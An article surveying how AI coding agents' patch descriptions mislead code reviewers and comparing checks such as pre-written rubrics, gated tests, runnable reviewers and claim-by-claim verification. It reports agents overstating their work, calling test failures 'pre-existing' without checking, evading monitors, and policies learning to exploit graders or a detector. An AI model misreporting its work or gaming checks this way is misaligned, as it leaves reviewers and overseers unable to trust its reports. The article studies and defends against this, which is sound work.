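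This disagreement is mostly about what the behaviour implies about the models' motives and about future risk. It matters less for code review, where an incomplete summary can mislead a reviewer whether or not the agent intended it to. Both sides agree that agents admit to skipped work when asked, which is more useful for review. If that is right, a summary is misleading partly because nobody asked the agent what it skipped, and a reviewer that only reads the finished summary can't ask.

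Another commenter, who regularly used Opus 4.6, said that several times a week the model broke a test and then called the failure "pre-existing", almost always without checking. Transluce often found the same excuse in its cases of monitor evasion, and found that agents seldom checked whether the errors were older than their changes. A reviewer would also have trouble verifying that claim unless it could run the tests on the code from before the change.

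### How common model review has become

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part and 325 finished. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and benefits if readers conclude that review is a bottleneck and that an agent shouldn't check its own work, so the numbers deserve some caution. The 47% is also hard to interpret because it could cover both a separate review by the same product and an agent rereading its own patch at the end of a session.

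In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code and not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Someone who reads mainly for intent depends a good deal on the description, because that is where the intent is written down.

Of the respondents, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects a team against false alarms but doesn't catch false approvals, which produce no flag. A team might notice false approvals later by counting the faults that reach users, but Kerner reports that only 22% of respondents said their organisations track such faults, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics.

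GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a notice from 1 September, announces that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default the assessment is only advice and doesn't count towards merging, though whoever reads the request next can see it. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can submit one that counts towards the number the project requires. Administrators can restrict these approvals to certain files, and a new change to the patch cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. The feature was in public preview, and the notice gives no adoption figures.

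Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GitHub tried two new versions of Copilot's code reviewer on 1.4 million pull requests. The cheaper version, Lite, has four reviewers vote on possible problems. Balanced has three reviewers and another model that checks their findings. GitHub estimated that Lite caught 57% of the issues in its tests and Balanced 61%. A third version, meant for a last check before merging, caught 67%. All three missed some issues, but these percentages don't measure how many were missed because of something the agent had written.

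### How often a false summary changes the verdict

Nobody seems to have published that number for real pull requests, and it can't be calculated by multiplying the existing figures. Moon and colleagues measured the effect of a planted comment, but they used contest solutions written by people and the same comment every time. Transluce's 1.8% is a share of sessions, and the claims in those sessions were addressed to users. Real agents' false summaries could be more persuasive than a stock comment because they fit the patch, or less persuasive because many are careless.

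A direct test would use real pull requests in which the agent misdescribed its patch. A reviewer would see each patch twice, once with the agent's description and once with an accurate one. Deleting the description would be a worse comparison, because the reviewer would also lose information about what the patch is for. Each version would need several reviews. Help Net Security notes that separate runs of the same model can spot different bugs, so a single changed verdict might be chance.

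Suppose 2% of 10,000 requests have a false description. If the description changes the verdict on 12% of those 200, there would be 24 cases to find. Reviewing both versions of each request five times would cost about $380, at the typical $0.19 for a Lite review. Most of the work would be in finding the 200. If a person needs ten minutes to compare a description with its patch, checking all 10,000 would take almost 1,700 hours. A model could narrow the list much faster, but it would tend to miss the false descriptions that mislead models, which are the ones the test most needs to include.

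## Reviewers that must run or check something before they approve

A reviewer that only reads can misjudge the code or believe a false description of it. Developers have tried to prevent both errors by tying approval to something the coding agent didn't write, such as a checklist drawn up before any patch exists, a test that works on a known correct patch, the result of running the code, or the log behind each of the agent's claims.

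### Checklists written before the patch

In the method from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives an issue and the repository from before the fix. It has up to 30 turns to look around, and then writes a checklist, or rubric, without seeing any attempted patch. The items cover where the changes belong, what the issue requires, whether existing tests and public interfaces stay intact, and how the code should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the checklist and one patch, and marks each item as met or not met:

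score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

GPT-5 doesn't see the trajectory. The researchers left it out because Jain and colleagues had found that an agent's reasoning can sway a grader.

They tested the method on 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue by two open-weight models, and compared it with other ways of choosing a patch:

| How the patch was chosen | Issues solved, Qwen3-32B | Issues solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
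|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Grader that reads the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist beat the next-best method with both models, by a modest 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 issues. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklist from the issue alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points. For Qwen3-32B, that drop would eliminate the checklist's entire lead over the plain grader.

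The method is also cheap, because the same checklist is reused for every attempt. Writing the checklist cost about $0.25 and grading each patch cost $0.003, which comes to $0.29 for 16 patches. Generated tests cost $0.52.

The checklists were often stricter than the tests, sometimes without good reason. On a subset of 100 tasks, the researchers looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. They had GPT-5 compare the failed checklist items with the correct fix and the tests. It classed 54% of the failures as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful because the items were redundant, contradicted the issue, or required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so the 54% may be too high.

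One checklist contained both kinds of item. Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when saving a chart with tight margins if the chart contained a smaller inset chart. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size, and it passed the hidden tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when laying out the saved image. The checklist exposed this fault because it required the inset to keep its position and size. It also required the patch to set a certain variable before a certain call, so a correct fix that worked differently would have lost points. A checklist for a Django issue was even more restrictive, limiting changes to 13 numbered lines of one file.

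An invented checklist for the date parser shows another weakness. The first patch handles only the two dates in the tests, and the second patch guesses which number is the day.

| Item | Weight | Two hard-coded dates | Day-month guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any valid day-first date | 3 | No | Yes |
| Always reads the first number as the day | 3 | No | No |
| Contains no dates copied from the tests | 3 | No | Yes |
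| Still accepts dates such as 2026-03-14 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes only the date function | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |

The guessing parser fails one of the most important requirements but still passes a threshold of 0.7. This does no harm if the team is choosing among several patches and one of them is a correct parser, which would score 1. A team that approves patches one at a time would have to make some items compulsory. If the checklist's author had not thought of the second item, the guessing parser would get full marks.

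The agent's summary can't change the checklist, and the judge doesn't read the summary, so this design removes much of the text that could mislead a reviewer, though comments inside the patch remain. The study used checklists only to choose among finished patches and left training for later work, so it didn't test how reliable they are when a policy learns from the scores. Wang and colleagues' policies learned to exploit biases planted in a rubric grader in most of their settings.

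### Tests that must first pass on a correct patch

In the first version of Rajan's procedure for repairing 11 weakly tested benchmark tasks, the model judge approved new tests that fail on correct code. One test passed the same username twice in one call, which causes an error. Another imported a module incorrectly and could never run.

The second version adds a program that applies the known correct patch and runs each new test on the patched code. If a test fails, the program discards it and requests another. Only tests that pass go to the judge.

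Of 111 tests, 65 failed on the correct patch, 40 passed, and 6 gave no clear result. That is a defect rate of 62% among the 105 clear results. After up to three rounds, 9 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired under the procedure. When requesting another test, asking for a new approach rather than simply for more tests made no difference. The gated run also cost less in model calls, $3.60 compared with $5.57.

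Rajan estimates that the gate would have left only 3 tasks repaired without a second try, based on applying the gate to the first version's tests. This estimate deserves some caution because the paper says the gate rejected 65 of 105 of those tests but elsewhere gives their total as 87.

The figure of 9 repaired tasks also depends partly on a model's opinion. The gate confirms that a test accepts the correct patch, but the judge still relies on reading to decide whether the test would reject the wrong one. Rajan already had the wrong patches and could have run each test on them to find out.

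Persuasive descriptions and comments have no effect on a test that has passed both checks. The test can still miss a bad patch if nobody tested the right input, and it can reject a good patch if it depends on some quirk of the correct one. In the date parser example, the gate would reject a test that expects 03/04/2026 to mean 4 March, but it can't supply a correct test for that date if the model never writes one.

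The gate can run only if a correct patch already exists. Benchmark tasks usually have one, as do many training tasks, because they come from issues that people have already fixed. A team reviewing new work has no such patch, so it can't use the gate.

### Using the old code as the reference

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta has used to generate tests for risky changes before they are merged. The system looks for a test that passes on the code from before the change and fails on the new code.

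Such a test proves only that the behaviour changed, which may have been intended. The team filtered the results with rules and language models, then asked 41 engineers whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight of them confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the alert.

One version of the system assumed that the change was faulty and tried to expose a difference. It found a suitable test for 4.0% of changes. Another version inferred the author's intent from the code, title and summary, listed what could go wrong, and wrote tests for those risks. It found a suitable test for 7.9% of changes. Many of the tests were false alarms, so these percentages don't measure how many bugs each version caught. They do suggest that a description helps a reviewer decide where to look, and a misleading one could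 presumably make it look in the wrong place.

This method catches changes that break something, but misses incomplete fixes. Neither faulty date parser alters how the program reads 2026-03-14. The old code crashed on every day-first date, so for those dates, a test that passes on the old code can only check that it crashes, which is the behavior the agent must change to resolve the issue.

### Reviewers that can run the code

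A reviewer with access to the repository can look up what a patch depends on and try it out. OpenAI gives its deployed reviewer this access because GPT-5 reviewed better with it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that they tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, at some cost in missed bugs, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They want a comment only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

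Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and the trust lost from a false alarm is equivalent to another 20. Posting a comment is then worthwhile, on average, only if the reviewer is more than 37.5% sure the bug is real. A reviewer that is 30% sure of a serious bug should therefore not report it.

That makes sense when a person also reads the patch. If the reviewer is the last check and a missed bug takes up ten hours, the same formula gives a threshold of about 5%. When a reviewer is tuned for busy engineers, a team that treats its lack of comments as approval is using the wrong threshold. OpenAI's reviewer left no comments on 64% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

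They use a different grader for training. This grader can be oversensitive because no engineer has to read its false alarms, and it can have extra information about the task. They argue that using one model for both jobs could harm both, because a policy trained against an oversensitive grader might write overcautious code.

Anthropic's reviewer is also designed to avoid false alarms. Several agents search for different kinds of problem, and then, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. A review took about 20 minutes and typically cost $15 to $25. However, the extra step checks only the problems that the agents report, so it doesn't test a patch that none of them flagged.

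The share of comments that engineers accept doesn't measure how many bugs a reviewer missed. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave nine review systems pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Their model judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into runnable tests and found that review tools identified about 40% of the issues.

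Newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) built the benchmark CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. People had found half of the bugs during review and half after the merge. The reviewer received the repository, the patch, and the pull request's title and description. It could run code and wasn't told there was a bug. A bug counted as found if it appeared in the reviewer's top five comments.

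| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 mini found about a third of the post-merge bugs here and about a third of the bugs in CR-Bench, where reviewers mostly worked from the patch alone. The comparison is loose because the bugs and instructions differed, but it suggests that better models account for more of the improvement than repository access does.

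Opus 5's 28% miss rate can't be read as a false approval rate, because a reviewer that misses the known bug may still object to something else. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark doesn't score the ones unrelated to the known bug, so the study gives no false alarm rate either.

On 800 more tasks from a large company's private code, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the patch itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or a trial run.

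Few reviewers made much use of their ability to run code. Across all models, reviewers spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running anything. Running code could reveal things that reading would not. For example, Opus 5 tested a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, on archived web pages and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages.

When reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it but failed to recognize the bug. They opened the file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, and every model endorsed it. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and judged the rest of the file against it.

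Running the code doesn't help if the reviewer takes the expected answer from the patch's own output. For example, it might run a date parser that guesses the order of day and month on 03/04/2026, get 4 March, and write a test that expects 4 March. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) calls this the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review. Its prompt for agents that check their own patches tells them to work out the correct answer from the issue alone.

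### Hiding the agent's text or checking it

A team could withhold the agent's text from the reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that hiding the description restored detection in half of the cases where biased text had misled a reviewer, and that also hiding the commit metadata restored it in most of the rest. This takes the least work of these measures, because it only reduces what the reviewer has to read.

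But the reviewer also loses whatever was true and useful in the text. Jain and colleagues' grader made worse choices when it saw only the patch, and Meta's system found more candidate tests when it used the title and summary. If a user wrote an issue, the reviewer can still learn the patch's purpose from it. But many changes have no issue, so the agent's description may be the only statement of purpose. Code comments are harder to withhold. A program can strip them out, but some record a constraint that the reviewer needs to know about.

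The alternative is to let the reviewer read the text but make it check each claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this called FaithDetector. It picks out the checkable claims in an agent's report and compares them with the log of the work that preceded the report. It then gives a verdict and the evidence for each claim.

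The researchers first annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat, the public dataset that Transluce also used, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Transluce's judge had found overselling in 34.7% of its public sessions. The two studies counted different things, but the problem looks about equally common in both.

They then tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims, against the same model (GPT-6 Astra) with a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims in the report:

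| | Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | Share of unfaithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| One-line request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed around 63 of them and the one-line request missed around 195, so the model could find many more false claims than it reported when asked in general terms. Greenblatt noticed something similar with the model that recognised cheating only when he asked about it.

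In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code had a button for loading more. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the one-line request turned up nothing clearly wrong with the report. FaithDetector can also be too literal. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

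The recall figure covers only claims the researchers extracted from the reports, so a false claim they didn't extract doesn't count as a miss. They also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

Most false claims are about work the agent really did. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done. It had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request used, so the pull request hadn't changed. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported this as "All clean", but that line can appear even when the checker has found errors, and a later run found one.

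A reviewer needs the full log from the system that ran the tests, not the agent's excerpt. A simple program can check some claims, such as whether a pull request added a test, against the list of files in the patch. According to *VeeReview* (2026), 21 of 77 generated statements that a pull request added no test conflicted with that list. Checking other claims requires a new experiment. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) checked agents' claims to have made programs faster by running the old and new versions and recording what each one did. Claims that came with a benchmark held up more often than claims supported only by reasoning. In one case, an agent claimed that its patch reduced the number of connections, but both versions opened six sockets and four connections.

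Checking claims can't expose a fault that the agent never mentions, so a description that read only "All tests pass" would pass the check. This matters most in training. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents for making no false claims would encourage them to leave things out, and that a policy might learn to evade the detector. They suggest scoring the report separately from the work and marking it down for excessive caution as well as overstatement, but they haven't tested this in training.

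### The date parser under each design

| Check | Two hard-coded dates | Day-month guess | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist written in advance | Caught if an item requires all day-first dates | Caught only if an item rules out guessing | Requirements left off the list | $0.29 per issue for 16 patches |
| Generated tests that pass on a correct patch | Caught by a test with almost any other day-first date | Caught only by a date that can be read two ways | Inputs without a test | About $0.33 per task in model calls, plus the correct patch |
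| Reviewer that can run the code | Caught by reading or by one trial | Caught if it tries such a date and takes the answer from the issue | Bugs it doesn't suspect, and false statements it accepts | About $3 per review with Opus 5 in CRBugBench, or $15–25 for Anthropic's product |
| Reviewer that doesn't see the description | Probably caught, as the trick is plain in the code | No more likely to be caught unless the description was the problem | Misleading comments, and faults that need the stated purpose to recognise | No extra model calls |
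| Claim-by-claim check | Caught if the agent claims to support day-first dates | Caught if the checker tests that claim with such a date | Faults that no claim covers | Extra model calls and a complete log |

All five should stop the hard-coded patch if they are applied with a little care. The guessing parser is harder to catch because somebody has to think of testing an ambiguous date, such as 03/04/2026. The example in the issue, 14/03/2026, doesn't reveal the fault because there is no fourteenth month.

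A team could combine the designs so that this depends less on luck. Before the agent starts, a different model would read the issue and list inputs with the answers it expects, and a program would later test the patch against that list. Neither the agent's description nor its patch could influence the list. The two models might still share a blind spot, especially if the same developer made both. A person could review the list first, since checking ten dates and their expected answers takes much less time than checking a parser.
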